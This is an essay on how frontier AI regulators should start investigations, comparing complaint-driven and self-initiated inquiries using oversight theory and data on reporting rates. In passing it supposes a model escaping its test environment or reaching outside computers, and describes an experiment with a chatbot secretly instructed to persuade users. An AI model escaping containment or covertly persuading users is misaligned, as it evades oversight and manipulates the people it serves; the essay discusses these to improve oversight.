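# Complaints or Self-Initiated Inquiries: How Frontier AI Regulators Should Start Investigations

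## Two ways to start an investigation, and the theory behind them

Regulators learn about misconduct mainly by waiting for someone to report a problem or by looking for problems themselves. Most agencies do both, and their statutes differ in how much of each they permit. The bodies that oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face this choice in practice. Much of what could go wrong at these companies would happen inside their own laboratories and data centres, where customers and the press could not see it.

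In law, a complaint-triggered power lets a regulator investigate only after someone outside it has complained, while a self-initiated power lets it investigate on its own decision. Officials can use a self-initiated power for a for-cause inquiry, which they open because of a specific sign of trouble such as a news report, or for a routine inspection, which they carry out on a schedule or at random without any suspicion.

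American law has examples of both approaches. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, generally investigates after someone has filed a charge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can open an investigation without a complaint. In the European Union, the AI Act puts general-purpose models under the European Commission's AI Office and leaves most other AI systems to national market surveillance authorities. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, these public bodies have nearly all the responsibility for supervision and enforcement.

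Hidden and diffuse harms rarely produce complaints. A hidden harm is a harm or danger that only insiders can see, such as an incident inside a laboratory. A diffuse harm spreads so thinly over many people that few of them notice it or find it worth reporting. The main question in designing a regulator's powers is how well each way of starting an inquiry works for these harms.

### Legal trigger, actual trigger and tools

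Debates about investigation powers often fail to separate the legal condition for opening an inquiry, the event that prompted it, and the tools officials use afterwards. Suppose a newspaper reports that a developer's model broke out of its test environment, and an agency with the power to start its own inquiries opens one the next week. The inquiry is legally self-initiated because the agency didn't need a complaint to open it, but the agency was responding to an alarm raised when an employee talked to a journalist.

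A formal complaint can also come from inside the agency. The EEOC's rules normally require a charge, but a member of the commission can file one in place of a worker. This commissioner charge meets the legal requirement, even though the agency itself decided to investigate. The commissioner may still be acting on something that workers told the agency's staff, so the form of the charge does not show where the information came from.

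Congressional oversight can also look self-initiated when a complaint prompted it. Committees can hold hearings without waiting for a complaint, but MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that they spend considerable resources monitoring executive agencies, often in response to groups unhappy with an agency's decision. Counting every hearing as self-initiated would therefore overstate how often Congress looks for problems unprompted.

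The same caution applies to a regulator's statistics, because a high share of self-initiated cases is weak evidence of how many problems the agency found by itself. If its staff open cases only after reading the news or hearing from a tipster, the power to self-initiate gives them more freedom to act on what they learn this way, but almost no help in finding other problems. Finding those requires a programme of active searching, with staff and a method for choosing where to look.

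The tools form a rough scale, and the mildest is a voluntary request, which the company may decline. A compulsory information order obliges it to answer. American agencies have several versions. A civil investigative demand, which the press often calls a subpoena, is a written order for documents, answers or testimony in a civil inquiry. A Section 6(b) order from the FTC requires a company to file a special report, and the FTC can issue one without suspecting a violation. In an inspection, officials examine premises, records or systems directly. In a model evaluation, they or their contractors test the AI system, for instance to see if it will help with a cyberattack. The EU's AI Act allows authorities to evaluate systems that present risks.

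Either kind of trigger can lead to any of these tools, from a polite letter to a full inspection. A legislature may also set different conditions for different tools, for example by letting an agency ask questions freely but requiring some ground for suspicion before it enters a building. A power to open inquiries without a complaint is therefore only as useful as the tools that come with it.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

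The standard vocabulary for the two ways to start an investigation comes from a dispute in political science about the United States Congress. Critics had long said that Congress neglected its duty to oversee the executive agencies. Some thought modern policy was too complex for legislators to follow, some thought legislators preferred to keep the bureaucracy out of politics, and others blamed a committee system too scattered to do the job. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that Congress did oversee the agencies, but in a form that took little visible effort, and that the critics had been looking for the wrong activity.

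They distinguished two forms of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative, to find and discourage departures from its goals. Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, lists the typical methods: reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies on its behalf. It gives them access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, and makes it easier for them to act together. Someone who dislikes what an agency has done can then raise the alarm. The terms also apply outside Congress. A police patrol is any oversight in which the overseer itself looks for problems, usually by sampling, and a fire alarm is any oversight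 that relies on affected people and groups to report them.

McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that Congress has both techniques available, that its members seek credit for benefits and try to avoid blame for harms because they want to be re-elected, and that the agencies act as agents of Congress, which can reward or punish them. They concluded that legislators would favour fire alarms for reasons of time, coverage and cost.

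McCubbins and Schwartz argue that a legislator on patrol spends hours on agency decisions that trouble no supporter, and gets no political credit for it. When an alarm goes off, somebody already objects and will be grateful for help. They also argue that a patrol sees only a sample and will miss violations outside it, whereas an alarm can come from anywhere an agency has hurt someone enough to provoke a protest. Citizens, interest groups and courts bear most of the expense of an alarm system, while Congress pays for its own patrols. Finally, legislators often write their goals so vaguely that nobody can tell whether an agency has violated them until someone's complaint about a particular decision gives the goal a concrete meaning.

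On this account, Congress will not neglect oversight, because fire-alarm oversight takes less effort and also serves its members' interests. Agencies have reason to behave even when no alarm sounds, because they expect one if they stray.

This is a deduction from assumptions about motives, and later evidence supports parts of it. Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. That fits the claim that Congress does not neglect oversight. It fits less well with the claim that Congress mostly waits for alarms, although many of those activities may themselves be responses to alarms. Hall and Miler (2008) add that individual legislators must sometimes step in before an alarm has any effect on the agency. Magazinnik also teaches an objection from the political scientist Rachel Potter,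 who holds that agencies do not simply submit to procedures but act first, choosing rules that constrain them in ways that suit them. Those being overseen have some influence over how oversight works, and companies have at least as much as agencies do.

### When a regulator watches a company

McCubbins and Schwartz wrote about legislators overseeing agencies. Their terms are now used well beyond Congress, and *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), on the design of AI compliance, cites their 1984 article. But a regulator overseeing a company is in a different position, and the case for alarms depends on conditions that may not hold there.

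Openness is the easiest condition to overlook. American agencies do much of their work in public because the law requires it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to write a rule must announce its intention and invite comments on its draft. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) observes that agencies must at least keep a paper trail. Interest groups can therefore raise an alarm about a rule before it takes effect. A company can train a model or give its own staff an early version without notifying the public, unless a specific law requires notice.

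Companies can also try to avoid detection. Heyes (1994), writing on environmental enforcement, brings together earlier research on what economists call concealment activity, the money firms spend on hiding violations from the regulator. In one model he describes, a firm that has already been caught can still hire lawyers to argue for a lower penalty. An alarm system depends on information getting out, and a company with reason to fear alarms can pay to keep more of it hidden.

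The coverage argument depends on victims knowing that someone has harmed them, and who did it. The entry *law, public enforcement of* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) makes this the central question in deciding who should enforce a law. Private suits make use of victims' knowledge of who injured them, which may explain why contract and accident law rely mainly on such suits. When victims lack that knowledge, or the injurer is hard to find, society may need public investigation, as it does for most crimes. A customer who pays for a frontier AI service that does not work knows whom to blame. If a thief uses a chatbot to empty someone's bank account, the victim knows about the loss but probably not about the chatbot. And when a model attempts something dangerous in a test and the engineers stop it in time, there is no victim to complain, though a regulator would badly want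 to know about it.

Alarms also depend on groups with the money and knowledge to raise them. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994) describes regulatory politics as a contest between an organised interest and a less organised one, such as producers against consumers, or polluters against the people who breathe the air. The organised side has the expertise to see what a decision means, while the other side must first work to find out. AI developers are organised in this sense and most of the people their products affect are not, so a diffuse harm can grow large without anyone capable of complaining about it effectively.

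Complaints may also be lopsided. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) discusses a model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which clients of a public service complain when officials refuse a benefit but keep quiet when officials grant one, whether or not it was justified. Students likewise protest unexpectedly low grades but never unexpectedly high ones. Users of AI systems have the same incentives. They have reason to complain when a model refuses a harmless question, but not when it gives them working instructions for a weapon. A regulator that relied on users would therefore hear a lot about models that are too cautious and very little about models that are too permissive.

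Skewed information of this kind distorts decisions as well as knowledge. In *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann, 1996), one-sided outside information produces one-sided political control. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* makes the related argument that regulatory decisions become biased and inconsistent when overseers rely on signals that are coarse compared with the complexity of what they regulate.

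Reporting must also be easy, and in Congress's own system it is easy only because Congress made it so. A citizen must generally show actual damage to their own interests to sue an agency. Some statutes define the right to sue broadly, and some agencies have offices of consumers' counsel that provide challengers with resources. Lupia and McCubbins treat the difficulty of reporting as something legislators can raise or lower. The EU's AI Act makes reporting easier for whistleblowers, since a recital confirms that Union law protects them, but it leaves out a major channel for everyone else. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Act gives citizens no private right of action. An affected person can alert the authorities but cannot sue the developer under the Act, which leaves any follow-up to the authorities.

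The argument about political credit applies least well to AI regulation. A legislator who wants votes loses little by missing a violation that bothers nobody, and wastes time by looking for it. A safety regulator is responsible for the harm itself, including harm that victims never trace to its cause. Alarms that can come from anywhere also don't help such a regulator much if they come too late. Congress can reverse a bad rule after the protests begin, but some of the accidents that worry AI regulators would be irreversible.

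Some of the 1984 argument for relying on complaints still applies to frontier AI. Inspecting a sample misses violations, a complaint gives a concrete meaning to a vague legal duty, and people outside the agency pay for part of the search. But cost may be less of an obstacle to patrols than it was for Congress, which had to watch the whole executive branch. Only a few companies work at the frontier of AI, so inspecting each of them regularly is more feasible than inspecting every employer in a country. The inspectors would, however, need scarce and expensive skills.

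### When an alarm deserves belief

A complainant may be a rival company, a dismissed employee or a campaign group, and each has something to gain. McCubbins and Schwartz said little about whether Congress could trust such complaints. Ten years later, Lupia and McCubbins took up the question in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* and a companion article, *Learning from Oversight* (1994), where they set out to derive the conditions under which oversight works instead of assuming them.

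They reasoned that an overseer has three possible sources of information: its own monitoring, a report from the party it oversees, or a report from a knowledgeable third party. Monitoring takes time and effort, which uses up some of the savings that made delegation attractive. The overseen party has the facts but may not want to share them. A third party spares the overseer the work of monitoring but has an opportunity to mislead it.

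Their model turns this into a small game. An agency has proposed a new policy to replace the status quo. Both policies are points on a line from 0 to 1, and each player has a favourite point and wants an outcome as close to it as possible. The legislature, which they call the principal, does not know where the proposal lies. An informed outsider does. The game then runs as follows:

1. The outsider tells the principal that the proposal is better for it than the status quo, or that it is worse. The outsider may lie.
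2. With probability *v*, a verifier reveals the truth. If this exposes a lie, the outsider pays a penalty *t*.
3. The principal may pay to investigate the proposal for itself.
4. The principal accepts the proposal or keeps the status quo.

The expected penalty for a lie is *t* × *v*. The most that an outsider can gain by changing the decision is the distance between the two policies, so lying is not worthwhile when the proposal is closer to the status quo than *t* × *v*. For example, with a penalty of 0.5 and a one-in-five chance of exposure, the expected penalty is 0.1. If the outsider then says "better", the principal can rule out that the proposal is worse and less than 0.1 from the status quo. But the proposal could still be much worse, because the outsider's gain from lying could then exceed the expected penalty.

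So a penalty deters lies that would gain the complainant little, but not those that would gain it a lot. A modest fine for false reports will not deter a company that stands to win a market if an AI regulator halts a competitor's model. The regulator therefore most needs some reason besides the penalty to believe a complaint when the stakes are highest.

Lupia and McCubbins identify four conditions that allow an overseer to learn from an alarm: a penalty for lying (discussed above), costly action, similar preferences, and a chance of verification. Costly action helps because an overseer who sees an informed person bear a cost to act can infer that the matter was worth at least that much to them. Similar preferences help because people who want the same outcome have little reason to deceive each other. Apart from a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, but if none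 of the four holds, the overseer learns nothing from the alarm. If monitoring is also too expensive, the overseer loses control of the power it has given the agency. The same holds for a regulator that relies on complaints it has no reason to believe and cannot afford to check.

These conditions conflict with the goal of making complaints easy to file. An engineer who risks their career to report a safety failure gives the regulator strong evidence that they, at least, consider it serious. An anonymous web form takes a minute to complete, and the regulator can't see what the sender risked or punish them for lying. Making complaints easier therefore brings in more of them but makes each one weaker evidence. Whistleblower protection has some of the same effect, though it also brings in people who would otherwise stay silent, and they may be the only witnesses to hidden harms. A regulator that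 wants reports to be both numerous and credible has to verify them.

Shared preferences offer little help in regulatory disputes. Bawn, in her comment on Lupia and McCubbins, points out that the groups on either side of a regulation nearly always want something more extreme than Congress or the agency does, and that Congress knows this. Legislators are less extreme because, unlike interest groups, they answer to mixed constituencies. AI regulators will be in a similar position, between developers who want fewer rules and campaigners who want many more. Most alarms will come from people who want the regulator to go further than it wants to.

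Such people can raise too many alarms. Cameron and Gordon describe work by Deborah Beim, Alexander Hirsch and Jonathan Kastellec on American appeal courts, where a dissenting judge on a three-judge panel can alert the Supreme Court that colleagues have departed from its doctrine. A judge whose views are too extreme dissents too often, over matters too small to be worth correcting. The Supreme Court may then ignore even the dissents that deserve an answer. In their own study of elections, Cameron and Gordon conclude that alarms from challengers can be very informative to voters, but only if voters can check the facts with almost no effort or expense. Otherwise the accused politician calls the charge fake and many voters disregard it.

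Lupia and McCubbins's own remedy is to set informants against each other. An interest group with a reputation to protect will hesitate to lie if a rival group is ready to expose it. They add that this works best on issues that matter to many informed groups. At a frontier AI laboratory, the only informed parties may be the company and a few employees. Competitors may be able to judge whether an allegation is technically plausible, but they cannot see the laboratory's logs.

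The regulator can see them if the law allows it to demand them. Congress created its own verifiers. Lupia and McCubbins cite the General Accounting Office, its auditor, which could examine agencies' books and carry out special investigations. A regulator can do the same with compulsory information orders or inspections. Both make false reports more likely to be exposed, and so make honest reports easier to believe. This is the strongest reason not to treat complaints and self-initiated inquiries as rivals. A regulator that cannot investigate for itself also has a weak alarm system, because people with a motive to lie can do so and nobody can check.

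### How to divide the work

An agency that has both methods still has to decide how much of each to use. *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1992) analyzes this choice as a problem in the economics of punishment. Its two techniques correspond closely to patrols and alarms. Monitoring is effort that the regulator commits before it knows of any offence, as in a traffic patrol, while investigation is effort that follows a report. A regulator can adjust investigation to the severity of the offence, for example by assigning ten officers to a grave report and none to a trivial one. It cannot adjust monitoring this way because it does not yet know what it will find, and this difference drives the paper's result.

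They conclude that a regulator must monitor if some grades of offence go under-reported or if investigation costs too much. In that case, it should deter small offences by monitoring alone, with fines that rise with severity, and not investigate them at all. For large offences, it should set the fine at the maximum and vary the rate of investigation.

Simple arithmetic shows why, assuming the regulator wants the expected fine to match the harm. If the largest possible fine is 100 and monitoring catches one offence in ten, an offence with harm of 4 needs a fine of 40, and one with harm of 10 needs the full 100. For more harmful offences, the regulator has to raise the chance of punishment instead. For an offence with harm of 50, that chance must be one in two. Reports let the regulator raise the chance for that offence alone. With patrols only, it would have to watch half of all activity,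 petty offences included, to reach the same chance.

The fines at the bottom of the scale are graduated because, if every offence carried the maximum fine, a company that had already committed a minor offence would have little reason to stop before a major one. *Specific versus General Enforcement of Law* (1989) arrives at a similar pattern by a different route. It distinguishes effort aimed at a single type of offence from general effort, like that of a police officer on the beat who may come across any type. When all effort is general, the best penalties are low for minor acts and rise with the harm done.

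Mookherjee and Png leave the gravest offences to investigation, which depends on someone making a report. That is reasonable in many fields, because large harms, such as a bridge collapse, are conspicuous. At a frontier AI laboratory, the gravest conduct may also be the most hidden, for example when managers conceal a test result that ought to have stopped a release. If nobody reports it, the chance of punishment falls to whatever monitoring provides. With the numbers above, the company then faces an expected fine of 10 for harm of 50. Mookherjee and Png's condition about under-reported offences is then met for the gravest offences, where under-reporting does the most damage, and regulators have to rely on monitoring much more than in ordinary law enforcement.

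A regulator can reduce the problem by choosing whom to monitor. It knows which companies run the largest training projects and which products reach the most people, even though it does not know the severity of an offence in advance. Monitoring those few more heavily costs much less than monitoring everyone more heavily. The result also assumes that companies respond to expected fines and that the largest fine is big enough to matter, which is uncertain for a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

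Reports can also come from the company itself. Kaplow and Shavell study self-reporting in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* and describe it as a common feature of law enforcement. In AI regulation it takes the form of the incident report, a notice of a safety event that a developer must or may send to a regulator. The company knows the most about the incident but also has the strongest reason to conceal it. Suppose a concealed incident carries a fine of 100 and the regulator would discover it one time in ten. The expected fine for concealment is then 10, so a company that cares only about money will report if the penalty for a reported incident is below 10. If inspections double the chance of discovery, it will report at any penalty below 20. Regulators therefore still need inspections even when companies have a duty to report, because a company with no chance of being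 caught would save money by saying nothing.

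## Estimating which harms complaints will reveal

A regulator's need for inspections depends on how many reports it would receive without them. Lawmakers can roughly estimate that number for each harm before they decide the regulator's powers. They should begin by asking who could notice the harm.

### From a harm to a complaint

Before a harm produces a complaint, someone it affects has to notice that something is wrong, trace the problem to an AI system and take the trouble to report it. People drop out at each step, so the number of complaints to expect is a product:

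people affected × share who notice × share who trace it to the AI × share who complain = expected complaints

Each share applies only to the people who completed the previous step. Two examples with invented numbers show how quickly the product of the shares shrinks. In the first, an AI assistant makes mistakes in benefit applications for 10,000 people. This harm is visible because anyone who checks the form can see the mistake. In the second, a chatbot causes diffuse harm by steering a million people towards insurance policies that cost each of them five dollars too much.

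| Step | Wrong benefit forms | Overpriced insurance |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Notice the problem | 5%, or 500 people | 0.1%, or 1,000 people |
| Trace it to the AI | 20%, or 100 people | 10%, or 100 people |
| Complain to the regulator | 2%, or 2 people | 1%, or 1 person |

An official who reads the one complaint about insurance sees a dispute over five dollars, although the buyers have lost $5 million between them.

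The actual number of complaints would vary by chance. If people decide independently whether to complain, the chance that no complaint arrives is about e⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the expected number. This chance is 14% for the forms and 37% for the insurance. Officials may want to see several complaints before they act. If they wait for five, they will open a case about the forms roughly 5% of the time and about the insurance less than 1% of the time.

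A regulator can try to raise each share, but some have more room to rise than others. A simpler reporting page might increase the share who complain tenfold, bringing in 20 complaints about the forms and 10 about the insurance. Even if everyone who traced the harm complained, the regulator would hear from only 100 people in each case, and for the insurance that is one buyer in 10,000. The insurance result depends mainly on the assumption that only 0.1% of buyers notice the harm. If the chatbot had to show the cheapest policy next to the one it recommended, and 5% of buyers then noticed the difference, the regulator could expect 50 complaints without changing its reporting page.

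Errors in the shares also multiply. If each of the three shares could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the estimate of two complaints about the forms becomes a range from 0.07 to 54. The calculation is therefore a poor forecast of the number of complaints, but it is more useful for ranking harms and finding the step at which most people drop out.

### When only insiders know

The calculation is different for a harm hidden from everyone outside the company, because only insiders can report it. Suppose ten employees know that a model gained access to computers outside its test environment, and each has a 3% chance of reporting it to the regulator. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, so the regulator has a 26% chance of receiving any report. If the regulator also carries out one inspection with a 30% chance of finding the incident, it misses the incident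 only when the insiders stay silent and the inspection fails. That happens 0.74 × 0.70 = 52% of the time, so the regulator's chance of learning about the incident rises to 48%.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Chance of any report | Chance with the inspection added |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 26% | 48% |
| 3 insiders know | 9% | 36% |
| 50 insiders know | 78% | 85% |
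| Each reports with probability 1% | 10% | 37% |
| Each reports with probability 10% | 65% | 76% |
| All ten report or none does | 3% | 32% |
| Inspection finds it 10% of the time | 26% | 34% |
| Inspection finds it 60% of the time | 26% | 71% |

The inspection adds 27 percentage points when three people know about an incident and only about 7 when fifty do, so it helps most with incidents that a company confines to a small team. Raising each insider's probability of reporting from 3% to a little over 6% would do as much as one inspection, so a law that protects whistleblowers well enough to double that probability would nearly match it.

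The starting case also assumes that the ten employees decide separately. People on one team share a manager and a view of what is normal, and if they all follow the same lead, ten insiders are no more likely to produce a complaint than one. It also assumes that inspections are as likely to succeed at companies with silent staff as at others. A company that frightens its employees may also clean up its records, in which case the combined figure is too high. The 30% is a placeholder, and the actual success rate depends on what the inspectors examine.

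### How often people report

American labour law offers some of the best evidence on real reporting rates. The Wage and Hour Division of the US Department of Labor enforces minimum wage and overtime rules, and complaints led to 76% of its investigations in 2008. *Improving Workplace Conditions Through Strategic Enforcement* (Weil, 2010), a report to the division, gives a conservative estimate of about 130 overtime violations for every complaint, a reporting rate of 0.8%. The figure comes from earlier research by David Weil, then an economist at Boston University, and his colleague Amanda Pyles. They compared the complaints in the division's case records with violations estimated from the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey.

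The ratio of complaints to violations varies widely between industries, for reasons that have little to do with how many employers break the law. Weil and Pyles found in 2005 that violations predict very little of the variation in complaint rates, according to Grittner and Johnson's *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (2020). *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, which covers both wage and safety law, came to the same conclusion. In Los Angeles County between 2016 and 2020, Rutgers researchers found the most complaints in food services, at 32 per 10,000 workers, but estimated the most violations in private households, at 4,052 per 10,000 workers.

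Weil and Pyles explained why workers might not complain even if they had nothing to fear. When a complaint leads an employer to pay everyone properly, all the workers benefit but only one went to the trouble of complaining, so each has a reason to leave it to someone else. AI users have the same reason, since each gains very little when a regulator corrects a product that millions of people use.

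*Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026) provides newer data from a survey of retail and food service workers. The survey asked workers directly about violations and how they responded, so the results don't depend on what inspectors found. Violations had affected 38% of the workers. Of those, 26.5% complained, mostly to management, and only 1.4% reported to a state or federal agency. Fear of retaliation partly explains these low rates. The Regulatory Review also reports that more than 22% of American workers say they would not report unsafe conditions because they fear what their employer would do.

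If ten insiders each report at 1.4%, instead of the 3% in the laboratory illustration, the chance of any report falls from 26% to 13%. Weil and colleagues also found that unionised workers complained to the government at eight times the rate of non-unionised workers. Unionised workplaces may differ in other ways, but if ten laboratory employees reported at eight times 1.4%, the regulator would hear from at least one about 70% of the time. These comparisons are rough. An engineer with other job offers may be less afraid to complain than a shop worker, but a shop worker who has lost wages has a personal reason to complain, while an engineer who sees a failed safety test usually does not.

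The survey's most useful finding for designing investigation powers may be the gap between the rate of complaints inside the company (26.5%) and the rate of complaints to the government (1.4%). If ten laboratory insiders knew of an incident and each was about as likely to raise it internally as the surveyed workers were, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one would do so, and the company would probably have a record of it. A regulator that can demand internal safety reports doesn't need an insider to take the risk of contacting it.

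### What fraud victims do

The most careful comparison of victims and complainants among consumers is *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018), by Devesh Raval, an economist at the FTC. Complaint data alone cannot show whether a community complains a lot because its members are quick to complain or because companies cheat them more often. To separate the two, Raval used nine completed legal cases in which the authorities had obtained the company's customer database, which gave him a list of the victims. He compared each list with complaints about the same company in Consumer Sentinel, a database that combines complaints to federal and state agencies with those to private bodies such as the Better Business Bureaus.

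In the largest case, 12.3 million victims lost roughly $40 to $90 each and made 4,271 complaints, or 0.35 per 1,000 victims. At the other extreme, 1,801 people lost about $2,800 each to MoneyNow, a business-opportunity scheme, and made 259 complaints, or 144 per 1,000, about 400 times the rate in the largest case. Larger losses generally led to more reporting, but victims of an imposter scam who lost about $500 complained almost four times as often as victims of another business-opportunity scheme who lost about $2,200.

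Complaint totals are misleading in a different way. The largest case had the lowest reporting rate but the most complaints, because it had so many victims. An agency that counted complaints would have noticed the case but badly underestimated it. Each complaint represented between $115,000 and $260,000 of losses, against about $19,000 in the MoneyNow case. An official who gave each complaint equal weight would have valued a dollar lost in the MoneyNow case at least six times as highly as a dollar lost in the largest case, where each victim lost less.

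Raval's figures also help test the invented numbers above. At his lowest and highest rates, 10,000 people with wrong benefit forms would make between 3 and 1,440 complaints, so the estimate of two is pessimistic but not absurd. A million overcharged insurance buyers would make about 350 complaints even at his lowest rate, far more than the estimate of one. The insurance estimate therefore assumes that a slightly worse recommendation is much harder to notice than an unexpected charge. This seems likely, but there appear to be no comparable figures for AI harms.

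Raval's sample also leaves out the frauds that matter most here, those that drew few or no complaints. To have enough data, he included only companies with at least 150 complaints, and the litigation had to be over. So 0.35 per 1,000 is the lowest rate among frauds that the authorities had already caught, and the true minimum is probably much lower.

Surveys avoid this problem because they ask a sample of the public whether anyone has defrauded them. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson 2021) used FTC surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017 and found that victims complained to someone beyond family and friends in about 45% of instances, but to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau in only 4.8%. As with wages, most complaints go to private parties, and a regulator sees them only if it asks for them.

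### Whose complaints go missing

Raval found that some groups of victims complain at lower rates than others, so a regulator can't get a fair picture of the harm by multiplying all its complaints by the same number. He had victims' addresses but not their race or income, so he compared about 28,600 postal areas using census data. As the share of black residents in an area rises from 0% to 100%, complaints fall by 61% relative to the number of victims. For Hispanic residents, the fall is 43%. These declines were statistically significant in six of the nine cases for black residents and in five for Hispanic residents.

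Raval tests possible reasons for the gap. It did not shrink among victims who had lost thousands of dollars and so had every reason to find out where to complain, which suggests that not knowing where to complain isn't the cause. Distrust of government probably isn't the cause either, because complaints to the Better Business Bureaus, which are private, showed the same pattern. Raval favours the broader explanation that people who have less trust in society, or feel excluded from it, are less likely to complain to anyone. If he is right, an AI regulator will not close the gap by advertising its complaint form.

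An agency can still correct its statistics for differences in how readily communities complain. Raval calculated that complaints from majority-black areas should count about twice as much as those from the median area. Heavily black communities complain only slightly more than communities with few black residents, but after this adjustment their estimated rate of victimisation is more than three times as high. Agencies also differ in whose complaints they receive. In a separate working paper on millions of complaints, Raval found that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer finance, receives far more complaints from black and college-educated areas than the FTC does. A legislature's choice of agency to receive AI complaints will therefore affect whose complaints arrive.

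Low reporting can also increase the harm itself. Grittner and Johnson studied the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, during the introduction of Secure Communities. Under this programme, local police shared arrested people's fingerprints with immigration authorities, which raised the risk of deportation. Counties joined at different times between 2008 and 2013, and industries differed in their share of Hispanic workers, so the economists could compare changes across counties, industries and years. In workplaces where all workers were Hispanic, complaints fell by at least 18%, injuries rose by at least 16% and safety violations also rose, relative to workplaces with no Hispanic workers.

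Grittner and Johnson conclude that employers spent less on safety because they expected fewer complaints. The effect disappeared where a union represented the workers, since unions help members complain anonymously. In the calculation above, the number of people affected therefore depends partly on the share who complain. A developer that knows its staff will not report incidents has less reason to prevent them.

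### The case for complaints

Complaints are still useful because they take few resources to collect and draw on local knowledge. OSHA could inspect fewer than 1% of the eight million workplaces under its authority in 2016, and workers are more likely than a central agency to know which machine has no guard. On average, complaints do point to danger. Grittner and Johnson found that parts of the economy with higher injury rates in one year had higher rates of complaint-driven inspections in the next, but the relationship reversed where many of the workers were Hispanic.

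Individual complaints are often accurate too. In fiscal year 2008, the Wage and Hour Division found no violation in only 20% of its complaint investigations, down from a peak of 41% ten years earlier. The division had begun to screen complaints more carefully before investigating, so an agency that investigated every complaint it received would find no violation more often.

The calculation should also include the share of complaints that officials follow up, because screening can remove many of them. The US Government Accountability Office's review *Fair Labor Standards Act* found that the Labor Department declined to pursue about 20% of wage complaints between 2014 and 2019. The rate varied widely by region, and the department did not systematically record its reasons.

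Most wage investigations that start with a complaint find a violation, yet violations explain little about where complaints come from. Both can be true because a complaint is good evidence about the workplace it concerns, while a lack of complaints reveals little about other workplaces. About 130 violations occur for each one that somebody reports. A regulator can safely use complaints to decide where to look first, but it should not conclude that a company with no complaints has no problems.

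### Four kinds of AI harm

AI harms fall into four kinds, depending on the step at which most complaints drop out. The illustrations above show visible, diffuse and hidden harms. The fourth kind is misattributed harm, which victims feel but blame on something other than AI.

| Kind of harm | Example | Who could notice | Where complaints drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | A chatbot inserts false claims into unrelated conversations | Any user | People can't be bothered to report |
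| Diffuse | A chatbot slants its answers slightly on one policy | Someone who compares many answers | Hardly anyone notices |
| Misattributed | A criminal uses a model to write convincing scam messages | The victim notices the loss, but only the developer or the criminal can connect it to the model | Victims do not trace the loss to the AI |
| Hidden | A model escapes its test environment | A few employees | Insiders fear retaliation or assume someone else will report |

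Whether complaints will reveal a harm depends on how someone causes it as well as on what they do. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users could see at once that something was wrong, and newspapers covered it within days, so regulators didn't need to search for the problem themselves.

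Users would find a quieter attempt at the same kind of influence hard to detect, and one experiment has measured how well they detect it. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was told to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation. The rest used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

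The covert version moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no version of the question, that is about 1 percentage point versus 21, and the 1-point estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. The subject seldom came up, even though the researchers chose one with many natural openings and later added news stories and suggested topics to create more. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it.

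People who did encounter the covert persuasion barely noticed it. On a five-point scale, people in the covert group rated the platform about 0.13 points higher on "trying to persuade" them than people using the unmodified chatbot did. They trusted it as much and sent about as many messages. They were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, so a company that tried this might lose some customers, but it is hard to see what users would complain about. Each saw only their own conversations, where an occasional remark about basic income looks like an ordinary opinion.

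If covert persuasion has as little effect as this experiment found, a regulator with few staff could reasonably give it low priority. But a 1-point shift among 10 million users would change the minds of 100,000 people, and Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election. Their instruction to the chatbot was also deliberately restrained, and a company could go further by training a model to be more persuasive. However, they argue that an effort strong enough to matter would also be easier to detect, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. An auditor could ask a chatbot the same questions every week and watch for changes in its answers. This is the simplest form of police patrol, and it doesn't require access to the company's premises or depend on users noticing anything.

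Misattributed harms, by contrast, produce plenty of complaints, but people who lose money to a scam complain to their bank or the police about the scammer, not about any AI the scammer used. Consumer fraud offers a partial parallel. Public Citizen's *New study confirms that few consumers complain to government agencies*, an article by a consumer advocacy group about the fraud surveys, reports that around 20% of debt-relief fraud victims complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, but less than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product did. People whose diet pills fail may think the diet failed. The share who complained to the seller ranged from 43% of people who paid for something that never arrived to 6% of people who paid for fraudulent computer repairs, perhaps because many of them believed the repairs were real.

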